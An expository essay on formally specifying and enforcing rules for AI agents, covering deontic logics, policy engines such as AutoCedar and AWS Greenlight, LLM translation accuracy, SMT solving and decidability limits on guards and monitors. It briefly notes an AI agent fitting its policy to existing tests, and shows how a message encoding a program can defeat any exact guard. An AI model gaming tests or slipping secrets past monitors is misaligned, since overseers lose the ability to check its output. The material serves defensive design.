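In Horty's logic, duties do not always carry over from one moment to the next. Suppose the customer-service agent ought to notify Ann today or tomorrow, and does not do so today. If letting today pass was one of the optimal choices, it follows that the agent ought to notify her tomorrow. If it was not, the duty may disappear, depending on the values of the remaining futures, even though it seems obvious that the agent should still notify her. A company that wants the duty to persist has to choose values that preserve it, or state the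 duty as a temporal formula with a deadline.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas wrote a program that checks whether a model of a car has a given duty, which is a different question from whether the car fulfils it. In *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, Rong and Ding (2025) combined time, agency and duty in one logic and proved that a program can decide whether any given formula of the logic is valid. The logic can express, for example, that a borrower must pay interest every year until repaying the loan. Each duty belongs to a particular agent, and nothing anyone does at a given moment can change what an agent ought to do at that moment.

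### Deontic rules for AI agents

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, June 2026) describes AgenticRei, a system that applies deontic rules to the tool calls and messages of AI agents. It converts each call or message into a subject, an action and a resource, such as "agent 7, read, Ann's record", and passes these to a logic engine outside the language model. The engine permits the action, prohibits it, or denies it by default because no rule permits it. This default reverses the definition of permission in standard deontic logic, where anything not forbidden is permitted.

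The policy language has four features that simple allow-or-deny rules lack:

| Feature | Example from Joshi and colleagues |
|---|---|
| An obligation attached to a permission | An agent may install software on a managed computer, but must then notify the head of security. |
| A waiver, which they call a dispensation | A payments agent need not report a transaction to the authorities if the other party is legally exempt. |
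| Priority between rules | Permission to export data with a compliance officer's approval overrides the general ban on exports. |
| Class hierarchies | A ban on reading protected health information also covers treatment plans and genetic test results, because the policy's vocabulary lists them as kinds of health information. |

With these features, the company could forbid the agent to send customer data, let a permission based on consent override the ban, and attach to that permission a duty to log each disclosure. Chisholm's paradox does not arise here because the duty follows from a permitted action, not from a violation. The closest AgenticRei comes to a contrary-to-duty obligation is alerting someone when the agent misses the deadline for an obligation.

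In preliminary measurements on one machine, a decision took less than 10 milliseconds, less than one of them in the engine. This is fast enough to check every tool call. However, the prototype only simulates credential verification, checking whether the named issuer is on a trusted list without verifying a cryptographic signature. Joshi and colleagues are still working to connect it to production agent systems.

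The guarantee is also weaker for duties than for prohibitions. The engine can stop a forbidden action, but for a duty it can only notify the agent, record the deadline and leave compliance to be checked in a later audit. For example, the software stays installed even if the agent never notifies the head of security.

Joshi and colleagues claim that current policy languages such as Cedar and Rego, which have no construct for obligations, mostly cannot express such policies. They concede that a policy author can write a separate rule that checks whether the required event, such as a log entry, has occurred, and connect the two rules by hand. This is the same approach as replacing O with an implication. Similarly, an author can list every kind of health record instead of using a class hierarchy, but someone then has to update the list for each new kind, whereas in AgenticRei they have to add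 it to the vocabulary. AgenticRei's advantage therefore seems to be mainly easier maintenance, because one change can update many rules and the engine keeps track of the deadlines.

Rules written in a richer language can still contain mistakes. The payment policy is supposed to require approval for high-value transactions and a report for those above a legal threshold. But as printed, its only rule permitting payments requires the treasury's approval and imposes a duty to report, whatever the amount. Because the engine denies anything that no rule permits, the agent could not pay a small bill without approval, and if it got approval, it would have to report the payment.

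### The logic that the EU AI Act needs

Laws written for AI systems combine most of these difficulties. Lawniczak (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, examined which logical features the Act's wording contains and which logics could represent them. Experiments with Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking proofs, covered the first three:

| Feature | Example from the Act | Suggested logic | Result |
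|---|---|---|---|
| Duty, prohibition, permission | "shall", "shall not", "may" | standard deontic logic | worked |
| Duty after a breach | a provider whose high-risk system does not conform must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it | dyadic deontic logic | worked |
| Duty of a particular party | providers must have a quality management system | logic of agency | problems |
| Belief | a provider has "reason to consider" that a system does not conform | epistemic logic | not tested |
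| Time | importers must check a system before placing it on the market | temporal logic | not tested |
| Exceptions | a ban applies "unless" the use serves certain purposes | defeasible logic | not tested |
| Vagueness | "strictly necessary" | fuzzy logic, with degrees of truth | not tested |

For the first two features, Isabelle's tools proved the conclusions that should follow from the encoded articles and found counterexamples to those that should not. Agency was harder to handle. The tools found no model of a logic combining time, duty and agency, probably because all its models are infinite, so they could not confirm that the encoding was consistent. Lawniczak then added agents to dyadic deontic logic in two ways. For the first, the tools found models with at most two possible worlds. The second could describe groups of agents more flexibly but had trouble with duties that arise after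 a breach, and the tools found no model of it with more than one world.

Formalising a single sentence of the Act often requires several of these features. Article 20 requires a provider to act if it considers, or has reason to consider, that its system does not conform. The formula that Lawniczak tested makes the duty depend on whether the system actually conforms. It therefore omits the duty of a provider that has good reason to suspect a fault in a sound system, and adds a duty for one that has no way of knowing about a real fault.

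Lawniczak's version of Chisholm's four sentences includes a rule that a provider must not take corrective action if its system complies. A reader suggested that "need not" might be a better interpretation than "must not". The rule would then be a permission instead of a prohibition, and the contradiction in standard deontic logic would disappear, because nothing would forbid the corrective action that non-compliance makes obligatory.

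## Translating written rules into formulas and testing the result

Almost every sentence of a written policy raises questions like the one about "must not" and "need not", and someone has to answer them before writing a formula to test. The usual steps, which don't involve the agent, are to split the document into single rules, name the predicates, draft a formula for each rule, test the formulas, and have someone approve them.

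### From a document to single rules

*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that follows these steps and uses a language model for the drafting. The system writes its rules in Cedar, a language for access policies. Each rule permits or forbids some kind of request, and a request goes through only if at least one rule permits it and none forbids it.

One example is a web app that a musician uses to share a new album. Band members may download tracks, the producer may "also" download them, nobody may download a track under embargo, and the app must refuse any request that the document does not describe.

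Even the predicate "band member" can be defined incorrectly. It has to mean that the user belongs to the band that made the album. If it means only that the user's role is "band member", a member of any band may download the album. No later test would find the mistake, because every test would use the same faulty predicate.

The word "also" could mean that being the producer is a second way to get permission, or that it is an extra requirement for band members. The musician clearly meant the first, but someone has to choose it for the program. The ban on embargoed tracks applies to both groups, so it has to go into both rules.

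A policy may also not state whether its list of permitted cases is complete. The album document states that everything not listed is refused. When a document doesn't specify this, AutoCedar sends the question to a reviewer, which may be a person or another language model.

AutoCedar uses the approved pieces to compute a floor and a ceiling for each kind of request. The floor is the set of requests the finished policy must permit, and the ceiling is the set of all requests it may permit. If the document's list is complete, the two are the same. The model writes the policy only after these bounds are computed. A solver then checks that the policy lies between them, and if it permits too much or too little, the model usually gets a counterexample and tries again.

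Suppose the customer-service agent's policy reads: "Couriers may have the customer's phone number if the customer agrees. They may also have the postcode." Readers will disagree about whether sharing the postcode also requires the customer's agreement. Both readings are easy to write as formulas, but logic can't determine which one the company wants.

### How accurately language models translate

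A formula can be well-formed and still have a different meaning from the text it translates. Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (*Planetarium*, 2024) had models translate descriptions of planning problems, such as restacking blocks, into a formal planning language. Of GPT-4o's attempts, 96.1% were well-formed and 94.4% described a problem that a planner could solve, but only 24.8% described the right problem. The best model, a version of Gemma 2 that they trained for the task, described the right problem in 34.2% of its attempts.

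Dantas and colleagues cite these figures as their evidence that specification is the bottleneck for safe agents, but one benchmark of older models is limited evidence for such a broad claim. Many of the errors also had little to do with the meaning of the text, because the models kept giving the objects types, which the version of the language in the prompt did not have. A planning problem consists of a starting state and a goal, so it does not test whether a model can handle "always", "until" or "unless".

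*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a translator into linear temporal logic that combines a language model with grammar rules and automatic repair. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six general-purpose models 15 requirements from real software documents, five times each, and judged all 450 formulas by hand. Vatsa and colleagues (2026) compared policies written in the Cedar policy language with 200 reference policies, using a solver to check whether both permit exactly the same requests.

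| Source | Translation into | Model | Well-formed | Correct in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues | planning problems | GPT-4o | 96.1% | 24.8% |
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | temporal logic | GPT-4o, given five examples | 78.2% | 14.7% |
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | temporal logic | its own translator | 93.7% | 27.8% |
| Newcomb and Ochoa | temporal logic | Claude Opus 4.5, first attempt | – | 75% |
| Newcomb and Ochoa | temporal logic | Gemini 3 Pro, first attempt | – | 81% |
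| Newcomb and Ochoa | temporal logic | GPT-5.2, first attempt | – | 83% |
| Vatsa and colleagues | Cedar | GPT-6-Luna, asked directly | – | 66% |
| Vatsa and colleagues | Cedar | GPT-6-Luna, with AutoCedar | – | 89% |

The rows are not comparable because the tasks differ in difficulty and in how strictly the answers were judged. Newer models do seem much better at this. But 15 requirements is a small test, and the 200 Cedar cases were probably easier than real documents, because a language model wrote their English text from structured specifications.

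The mistakes that remain are not random. Newcomb and Ochoa's models failed most often on a requirement that looks simple: manual override is allowed except during two operating conditions, called EMCON and HERO. Only 17% of the attempts were right. A typical one was

□(a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h → ○p)

Here a means that an automatic mode is active, e and h that the system is in EMCON or HERO, and p that manual override is permitted. The antecedent is false during EMCON, so a system can permit manual override during EMCON and still satisfy the formula, even though the requirement is meant to prevent this. The translation also needs □(e ∨ h → ¬p). Translating "only authorised users" by a formula that does not restrict unauthorised users is the same kind of error.

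The models did next worst on the requirement that only the person who started a call may talk and the others may only listen. Their formulas often covered the caller but left out the listeners, or the reverse. About a quarter of all the formulas in the test were wrong. Among the faults, Newcomb and Ochoa counted 32 omissions of part of the requirement, 29 badly formulated predicates, and 23 formulas that could be true when someone broke the rule. Only two were syntax errors, so a syntax checker would have missed almost all the faults.

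### Clarifying questions and smaller steps

Splitting up the translation can reduce such mistakes. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), a language model first breaks each requirement into its parts, and fixed rules then assemble the formula. This helps with long sentences, but it can't supply information that the text leaves out. When an aerospace requirement says that something must happen "as soon as possible", the system tends to use ◇ ("eventually"), which a response three hours later would satisfy.

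In such cases someone has to ask the requirement's author. *ClarifySTL* (2026), which translates requirements into signal temporal logic, works out what to ask by drafting several formulas for the same requirement. A language model turns each formula back into English and compares the descriptions with each other and with the original. Where they differ, the requirement is probably ambiguous, and the model asks the user about that point. For "as soon as possible", one draft might set a one-second deadline and another no deadline, so the model would ask how long the response may take.

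A solver could compare the drafts more exactly by finding a trace on which two of them disagree. Anyone at the company can answer a question like "Ann consents on Monday and withdraws on Tuesday. May the agent send her number on Wednesday?", but choosing between ◆Consent(c) and ¬Withdraw(c) S Consent(c) takes some training. Agreement between drafts is weaker evidence than disagreement, because a model may make the same mistake every time.

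*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) uses a related check that needs no user. It translates a rule into a formula, the formula back into English, and the English into a second formula. A solver then tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. On rules from statutes, equivalence was a useful sign that the translation was faithful. Still, a separate test that compared the texts found a shift in meaning in about 16% of the rules that passed. That test can be wrong too, so the figure is an estimate. A shift in meaning can pass the solver's check because an exception dropped in the first translation will also be missing from the English version and the second formula.

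### How an SMT solver works

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver takes a formula with unknowns and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist, though on hard formulas it may stop without an answer. A theory here is a set of facts about numbers, text or lists that the solver can use. To check whether a formula is true for every input, one negates it and has the solver search for values that make the negation true. If none exist, the original formula always holds.

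Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026), published in August, introduces a verifier of this kind for the Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for writing policy rules. It runs on the solver Z3. In one example, an engineer assumes that every network request uses either a low port number or a high one:

port > 1024 ∨ port ≤ 80

The negation is port ≤ 1024 ∧ port > 80. Roughly speaking, the solver works on it in two layers:

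1. It replaces the comparisons port > 1024 and port ≤ 80 with the letters A and B, so that the negation becomes ¬A ∧ ¬B. This is true only if A and B are both false.
2. It then uses arithmetic to see whether any whole number makes both comparisons false. The number has to be greater than 80 and at most 1024, and 81 fits.

The verifier reports the rule as violated and prints only one counterexample, port 81. But the same two inequalities hold for every port from 81 to 1024, so the rule leaves out 944 values, including 443, the usual port for secure websites.

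Suppose someone instead wants to know whether a port can be both low and high, A ∧ B. The first layer sets both letters to true. The second finds that no number is both greater than 1024 and at most 80, and rules out this combination. No other combination makes A ∧ B true, so the solver has proved that there is no such port. Because it does not try the numbers one by one, the method also works when there are infinitely many.

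The example contains another slip that the solver cannot find. Google describes the low ports as those "under 80", but the formula also accepts 80. The engineer could have wanted either, and the solver checks only the formula.

### Testing for consistency and for changes

Most of the tests that people run on policy rules are searches of this kind. In the table, R is true of a request if the rules permit it:

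| Question | The solver searches for a request where |
|---|---|
| Do the rules permit anything? | R |
| Do they forbid anything? | ¬R |
| Does the new version permit anything that the old one forbade? | New ∧ ¬Old |
| Do the two versions differ at all? | (New ∧ ¬Old) ∨ (Old ∧ ¬New) |
| Do the rules permit anything that requirement S forbids? | R ∧ ¬S |

The first search should find a behaviour the rule permits, because a rule that permits nothing usually contains a contradiction. The second should find a behaviour it forbids, because a rule that forbids nothing is pointless. AutoCedar runs both searches on every piece before a reviewer sees it. An idle agent satisfies the running condition, so the first search has to be combined with the vacuity test.

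#### Conflicts between rules

Two rules can conflict even though some case satisfies both. Suppose the company adds a duty to give the courier the customer's number for every home delivery:

- HomeDelivery(c) → SendNumber(c)
- SendNumber(c) → Consent(c)

The two rules conflict when a customer has a home delivery but has not consented, since sending the number breaks the second rule and not sending it breaks the first. Together they imply HomeDelivery(c) → Consent(c), which nothing guarantees. A solver that searches for any case satisfying both rules misses the conflict because it immediately finds a customer who has consented. A better search fixes the facts that the agent cannot control, here a home delivery without consent, and finds no action that satisfies both rules.

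Cedar would hide this kind of conflict, because a rule that forbids a request always overrides one that permits it. The policy would still give a definite answer to every request, but some customers would never get their parcels. Before writing the policy, AutoCedar therefore checks whether the conditions for each kind of permission can all be true together. If they cannot, it removes conditions one at a time until every remaining condition is needed for the contradiction, so the reviewer can see where the problem is.

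Cedar and CEL rules apply to one request at a time. To test a temporal formula in the same way, one can fix the length of the trace and give each predicate a separate unknown for each event. On a trace of five events, ◆Read(Ann) at event 3 becomes Read₁ ∨ Read₂ ∨ Read₃. The search then covers every trace of five events but would miss a conflict that appears only with a sixth.

#### Old and new versions

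Comparing versions matters more now that AI agents edit policies. In another of Google's examples, a rule permits ports 80 and 443 in production:

(is_prod ∧ port = 80) ∨ (is_prod ∧ port = 443)

An agent tries to shorten it and writes

is_prod ∧ port = 80 ∨ port = 443

Because "and" binds more tightly than "or", is_prod no longer applies to port 443. The solver finds a request to port 443 outside production that only the new version permits. Both versions would have passed tests that contained only production requests.

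The last row of the table needs a separate requirement to compare the rules with. In Google's example, the requirement is that a policy for starting programs on a cluster of machines must refuse any unapproved request that does not come from an administrator. The policy's first rule admits every privileged program in production, so the verifier returns an unapproved request for such a program from a user who belongs to no group. The rule is easy to overlook because the next one requires approval.

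Google says that a report of a violation is always a real, reproducible bug. The verifier avoids false reports partly by returning "Inconclusive" when a possible violation depends on a custom function whose meaning the solver doesn't know. For the customer-service agent, Contains(m,f) would be such a function, particularly if a language model evaluates it. The solver can still test how the rules combine, but not whether Contains recognises a paraphrase. The search through nested lists also has a depth limit, so finding no violation in such data covers only structures up to that depth.

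### Testing against examples

A solver can compare a formula with another formula, but only people can compare it with what they meant. The most direct way is to write short traces, decide what the verdict on each should be, and then evaluate the formula. Take this version of the running condition, with the exception for messages to the customer:

□ ∀m ∀c (Output(m) ∧ ◆Read(c) ∧ ¬ToSubject(m,c) → Comply(m,c))

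Suppose Comply uses ◆Consent(c), which ignores withdrawals.

| Example, after the agent has read Ann's record | Right verdict | Formula's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| It tells the courier that a parcel is ready. | permitted | permitted |
| It sends the courier Ann's number without her consent. | violation | violation |
| It sends Ann her own number. | permitted | permitted |
| Ann consents and then withdraws, and it sends the courier her number. | violation | **permitted** |

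The fourth example reveals the mistake about withdrawn consent. The searches in the previous table could have found it only if someone had already written a requirement about withdrawal.

People should write the examples before they see the formula, since it is easy to accept whatever result a formula gives. Withholding some examples from the model that drafts the formula also helps. Google warns that an AI agent may fit its policy to the existing tests and then fail in production.

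Testing a rule on example calls can catch errors that basic solver tests miss. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) includes a Cedar rule from a clinical policy. The rule's description requires an unambiguous patient identifier before the agent retrieves a patient's data, but the rule itself checks for the text `"patient_id":null` in the tool call. A call with an empty identifier or no identifier field does not contain that text, so this rule would allow it unless other software fills in the missing value as null. The rule would pass the basic solver tests because it is well-formed, permits some calls and forbids others. Two or three example calls without an identifier would probably have shown the gap.

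#### Altering the formula on purpose

Examples can also be too weak to reveal errors in a formula. To test them, one deliberately changes the formula and evaluates it on the same examples again. At least one verdict should change.

Replacing ◆Read(c) with Read(c) in the condition above changes the second example from a violation to permitted, because the agent is not reading the record when it sends the message. Removing ¬ToSubject(m,c) makes the example with Ann's own number a violation. Rechecking the examples therefore detects both changes. However, redefining ToSubject(m,c) to require only that at least one recipient is c leaves all four verdicts the same, even though it creates a loophole for messages to other people that copy Ann in. Detecting this change requires a fifth example with two recipients, which a solver can find by searching for a message on which the two definitions give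 different results.

Vatsa and colleagues tried one such change on the album policy, deleting the rule about embargoed tracks by hand. The solver returned a request that the altered policy permitted but the ceiling did not, in which the producer, who is not in the band, downloads an embargoed track. The ceiling was therefore strict enough to catch that mistake.

### An 88-rule clinical policy

Mondl and colleagues tested automatic translation on a longer document, a policy of 88 rules for an agent that works with electronic patient records. Hong and colleagues had used GPT-5.2 to draft the policy for earlier research and had coded 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro translate the policy into Cedar. A program checked each draft for syntax errors, contradictions and vacuous rules, a second language model judged whether the draft matched the text, and Gemini revised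 it.

They then replayed recorded runs of the agent through the finished rules. Among the runs in which someone had tried to manipulate the agent into breaking the policy, 99 contained an attempt to write to a patient's record, and the rules blocked all 99. However, the rules also blocked 253 of the 259 runs with a write on ordinary tasks. A rule against all writing would have blocked the 99 as well, so the result does not show that the rules can distinguish bad writes from good ones.

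Two rules account for much of the blocking. One requires the agent to restate who the patient is before any write, and the other requires the user to confirm. Each fired 416 times, more than any of the other rules, presumably because the recordings rarely contain such an exchange. Mondl and colleagues may have translated the policy faithfully, in which case the policy itself does not suit these tasks. They set out to measure how much of the policy the rules cover and did not test whether an agent could still do its job.

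The evidence on coverage is also weaker than it first appears. In four of the six comparisons, the rules blocked more runs than Hong and colleagues counted as unsafe, but Mondl and colleagues say this happened consistently, because their rules cover more of the policy. When the agent used plain web requests instead of purpose-built tools, the rules blocked 30.3% of the ordinary runs, whereas Hong and colleagues had counted 39.0% as unsafe. Of the 29 rules that blocked anything, 14 came from the program code of Hong and colleagues' server, not from the policy text. Mondl and colleagues included these for a fair comparison and labelled them, but they provide little evidence of how well a model translates a document.

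Some of the 88 rules have no formula. Four of the document's eight sections, which cover matters such as how the agent presents itself and frames clinical reasoning, produced no Cedar rules because a program cannot tell from a tool call whether the agent followed them. Since Cedar doesn't store earlier requests, a separate program has to read the history and set values such as "the user has confirmed this write". The solver doesn't check whether these values are correct. If that program counts "yes, but wait" as a confirmation, the rules will permit the write and every test of the rules will still pass.

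### AWS Greenlight

Amazon Web Services (AWS) released a preview of Greenlight, a commercial service that combines many of these steps, at its conference in December 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, a company first chooses material such as procedures, security standards and logs of tool calls, and a language model drafts rules from it. Greenlight then flags conflicting rules and looks for ways the agent could reach resources outside its approved access. Before accepting a change, the company can see which scenarios and recorded calls the change would block. Once the company approves the rules, Greenlight applies them outside the agent, where the agent cannot alter them.

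Replaying recorded calls is probably the most useful of these for people who don't read formulas. If a hospital had replayed its ordinary work through the clinical rules above, it would have seen almost every write on the list of blocked calls. But a replay tests a rule only on calls the agent has already made. If the agent has never sent a message to two recipients, the replay will not reveal the mistake in ToSubject.

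Drafting rules from past behaviour has a different risk, because that behaviour may have been wrong. ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* reports that Greenlight also infers rules that nobody has written down. If the customer-service agent has been giving couriers the customers' numbers for months without consent, this will look like normal practice in the logs, and a rule inferred from them might permit it. To reject that rule, the person reviewing it has to know that the practice was wrong.

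The same article quotes AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, as saying that the logic proves there is "no chance of misinterpretation". That can be true only after the translation. A solver evaluates the finished formula the same way every time, but the language model that wrote it may have translated the policy incorrectly. A company representative is more cautious in *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, a report from the Czech technology site Computertrends, saying that the proof holds only for the rules and the system that the customer has specified.

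### Consistent rules that are wrong

Vatsa and colleagues' experiments show how much the result depends on setting the right bounds before the solver runs. When the researchers supplied the floors and ceilings, AutoCedar found a policy that satisfied them in all 221 tasks, after fewer than three attempts on average and for less than five cents each. When the system had to work out these bounds from English text, it completed 197 of 200 policies. All 197 passed every check, but 19 were wrong.

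The bounds were wrong in all 19 cases. In 16, the floor required the policy to permit requests that the reference policy denies. In two, the ceiling ruled out requests that the reference policy permits, and in one, both happened. A better solver would not have helped, because the policies did satisfy the bounds. More attempts at writing the policy could only have produced others that satisfied the same wrong bounds.

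This approach relies mostly on whoever approves the pieces. AutoCedar makes that job easier by showing the reviewer one small rule at a time, in plain English, next to the sentence it came from. If a rule later turns out to be wrong, only the pieces that depend on it need a new review. Vatsa and colleagues have not yet tested the system with human reviewers, so it is unclear how many of the 19 mistakes a person would have caught, or how carefully a person would still be reading by the eightieth rule.

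## Which conditions can be checked at all

A formula can express a mandate perfectly and still have no program that evaluates it correctly in every case. Faster computers and better detectors don't help, because the obstacle is mathematical. It makes sense to look for this problem before choosing a tool, because if it exists, the company will have to accept some errors or check something else.

### Decidability, halting and Rice's theorem

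A set is decidable if some program can take any item, stop after finitely many steps, and correctly answer whether the item is in the set. The set of messages that contain Ann's phone number is decidable, because a program can search each message from beginning to end. Speed does not matter, so a program that takes a century still counts.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide whether an arbitrary program will eventually stop. Suppose a program D could do this. Someone could then write a program G that takes the text of any program and uses D to check whether that program stops when given its own text. If D outputs yes, G runs for ever, and if D outputs no, G stops. When G is given its own text, D's output is therefore wrong whether it is yes or no, so D cannot exist.

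A set is called confirmable if some program eventually answers yes for every member and never for anything else, though it may run forever on non-members. The set of programs that stop is confirmable, because one can run a program and answer yes if it stops. The set of programs that never stop is not confirmable. If it were, one could run both confirming programs side by side until one of them answered, and this would decide halting, which no program can do.

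In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to almost every question about what a program does, as opposed to what its text looks like. A version for traces, by Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, suits agents that write and run scripts. Suppose the customer-service agent may write scripts, and the company forbids any script that would ever e-mail Ann's record to an outsider. For any program e, someone can write this script:

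1. Run e without any visible action.
2. If e stops, e-mail Ann's record to an outsider.

The script breaks the rule if and only if e stops, so a program that could classify every script correctly would solve the halting problem. A similar construction works for any rule that depends only on the actions a script performs, provided that the rule permits some scripts and forbids others. It does not work for the rule "the script must not e-mail the record within its first 1,000 steps", because a program can run the script in isolation for 1,000 steps and check whether it e-mails the record.

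### When a perfect guard exists

Amer and colleagues call a guard sound if it blocks every forbidden output, permissive if it passes every permitted output, and exact if it does both. A guard can trivially be sound by blocking everything or permissive by passing everything. Their main theorem is that if a language model can produce any finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if the set of forbidden outputs is decidable.

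If the set of forbidden texts is decidable, the guard can run the program that decides it. Conversely, if an exact guard exists, the set is decidable. To check whether a text w is forbidden, one first needs a prompt to which the model could reply with w, because the guard inspects a prompt together with an output. One can find such a prompt by trying every combination of prompts and random choices until the model produces w. This search must end because the model can produce any text. The guard is exact, so its verdict on that prompt and w is correct.

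If the set is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many errors. If a guard made only finitely many, someone could list and correct them, and the corrected guard would decide the set. A sound guard never passes a forbidden output, so it must block infinitely many permitted ones. The theorem also applies if the guard is a language model. A guard that tosses coins is still wrong at least half the time on some output.

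Whether an exact guard exists therefore depends on how the company defines a forbidden output:

| Forbidden outputs | Exact guard? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that contain a field of Ann's record | yes | A program can search the text. |
| False statements about adding whole numbers | yes | Logicians have a procedure that decides them. |
| False statements about adding and multiplying whole numbers | no | This follows from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. |
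| Scripts that would ever e-mail the record | no | This follows from Rice's theorem. |
| Scripts that would e-mail the record within 1,000 steps | yes | A program can run them for 1,000 steps. |
| Messages that would lead an ideal reader to a field of the record | no | Such a message can contain a program. |

The first and last rows correspond to two readings of Comply. If Comply means "contains no field of the record", an exact guard exists, but it lets through "the flat above the bakery". The company can add that phrase to a list of aliases, and the condition remains decidable as long as the list is finite.

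If Comply means "would not let an ideal reader infer the record", no exact guard exists, at least for one precise version of "ideal reader". Amer and colleagues consider a recipient who has unlimited time and memory and runs any program encoded in a message without error. Suppose the agent writes: "Run program e. When it stops, add 1 to each of the following digits and write down the result." If the resulting digits are Ann's phone number, the recipient writes it down if and only if e stops. A guard that judged every message of this kind correctly would solve the halting problem.

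A real courier would ignore the instruction, or perhaps add 1 to the digits straight away. Amer and colleagues stress that their result is not a theorem about persuasion and applies to a person only if that person would carry out encoded programs in this way. For ordinary readers, the company's difficulty is that nobody has defined exactly what they would infer.

### Why actions are easier to check than text

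A monitor watches events one at a time and can stop the next one. Amer and colleagues prove a matching theorem that an exact monitor exists if and only if the set of forbidden finite traces is decidable. This condition is often much easier to satisfy than the earlier limit, although the two sound alike.

To enforce the rule against scripts that e-mail Ann's record, a guard that reads the script beforehand has to predict whether it will ever reach the e-mail step. A monitor can instead let the script run and intervene only when it is about to send the record. If the forbidden action is recognisable when the script attempts it, the monitor prevents every violation and never stops a script that would not have broken the rule. This method requires a definite list of forbidden actions and a monitor that sees every action and can stop each one.

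The advantage disappears if an action is forbidden because of the text it delivers. Before the agent sends a message, the monitor has to decide whether the message is permitted, which is the same problem as the guard's. In the running condition, Read(c) and Output(m) concern actions, but Comply(m,c) concerns text. An exact monitor therefore exists if Comply(m,c) is defined as "contains no field", but not if it is defined by the judgement of an ideal reader.

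The company could avoid judging text by adopting Schneider's stricter rule, which refers only to actions and forbids any message after a read. Amer and colleagues mention that if the harm lies in something the recipient does later, a monitor that also watches the recipient can stop that action instead. This could work if the recipient is another of the company's agents, but not if it is Ann's landlord.

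### What evidence can confirm before a program runs

A company cannot always watch every action a script takes, so it may want to approve scripts in advance. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) studies a gatekeeper that reads a program and must back each verdict with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Pérez-Acle asks whether such evidence exists for every program that complies with a rule, and for every program that violates it.

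When a program breaks a "never" rule, the evidence is the number of steps it takes to do the forbidden thing, and anyone can check this by running the program for that long. But compliance cannot always be confirmed. Pérez-Acle's example, adapted from a 2021 paper by Alfonseca and colleagues, is a program that solves a puzzle and then opens a safe. It obeys the rule "never open the safe" exactly if the puzzle has no solution. Likewise, the script that runs program e and then e-mails Ann's record is safe exactly if e never stops. If every safe script had checkable evidence of its safety, then whenever a program never stops, one could confirm that it never does, which is impossible.

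Confidentiality and eventual response are worse, because some violations also lack evidence. Confidentiality here is a form of noninterference: the script must publish the same messages whatever the secret is. For each requirement, a script can be built around an arbitrary program e:

| Requirement | Complies exactly if e never stops | Violates exactly if e never stops |
|---|---|---|
| The script never e-mails Ann's record. | It runs e, then e-mails the record. | – |
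| Its replies do not depend on Ann's debt. | It runs e, then reveals whether she is in debt. | If she owes nothing, it replies "Received" at once. If she is in debt, it runs e first. |
| Every customer eventually gets an answer. | Before answering customer number n, it runs e for n steps, and hangs if e has stopped by then. | It runs e before answering anyone. |

Each script in the middle column shows that compliance cannot always be confirmed, and each script in the right-hand column shows the same for violations. Many individual leaks can still be proved, for example when the script replies "no debt" in one run and "in debt" in another. A leak is harder to prove when one run has not yet replied but still might. Pérez-Acle's observer has no clock and cannot tell a slow run from one that has stopped, so a different definition of what outsiders can see could give a different result.

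Goldbach's conjecture, still open when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program can check the even numbers one by one and open a safe if it finds an exception. In tests of up to a million steps, it never opened the safe, but certifying that it never will would require proving the conjecture. A similar program based on the false claim that every square is below one million opened the safe at step 1,001.

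Pérez-Acle also identifies the rules about visible behaviour for which compliance can always be confirmed. These are the rules for which a finite record can establish compliance for good, and a program can list all such records. "On this request, the script logs its purpose before it writes anything" is such a rule, since nothing the script does after logging its purpose can undo its compliance. "It never sends the record" is not, because the script could always send it at the next step. A company that has a choice can therefore require a visible step that establishes compliance. This helps only if the visible step is what the company cares about, and logging a purpose doesn't keep Ann's number private.

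### What a time limit changes

If the company stops every script after T steps, the rule "never e-mail the record within T steps" is decidable, because the checker can run the script for T steps in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its actions have no outside effect. A checker that could reach the right answer faster by reading the script would be preferable.

Pérez-Acle shows that no checker can always tell, well before a script's time limit, whether the script will e-mail the record. For any checker, someone can write a script that runs the checker on the script's own text and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The script e-mails the record if the verdict is "permitted" and does nothing if it is "forbidden". If the verdict comes well before the limit, the script has time to do this, so the verdict is wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore run for as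 long as the limit, up to a constant factor, on some scripts. A faster checker must sometimes be wrong or decline to answer.

Pérez-Acle built such opponents for eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for the full limit was right every time. The other seven were wrong about their own opponents at every limit. One of these ran the program for half the limit, and another searched the program's text for the forbidden operation.

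The same argument applies to real computers, even though their finite memory makes everything about them decidable in principle. A machine with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states, so it must eventually stop or repeat one. But an always-correct checker may need on the order of 2ᵐ steps, and with only 300 bits, 2ᵐ already exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe.

### Approving some programs instead of judging all of them

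A gatekeeper often does not need to judge every program. Suppose the company needs only scripts that insert two dates into a standard sales query. A program can recognise these scripts from their text, and the gatekeeper can refuse everything else. It will refuse some safe scripts, but the company may not need them.

Under Pérez-Acle's admission theorem, a gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can meet its obligations if and only if some decidable set contains every program it has to admit and no forbidden program. If it may keep some programs waiting indefinitely, a confirmable set is enough. The difficulty returns if the company insists on admitting every safe program, because the set must then contain exactly the safe programs.

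The Linux kernel uses this approach for extension programs, admitting only those that its verifier can prove safe. Default denial for messages works the same way. The company can recognise a standard text without deciding what every other text might reveal.

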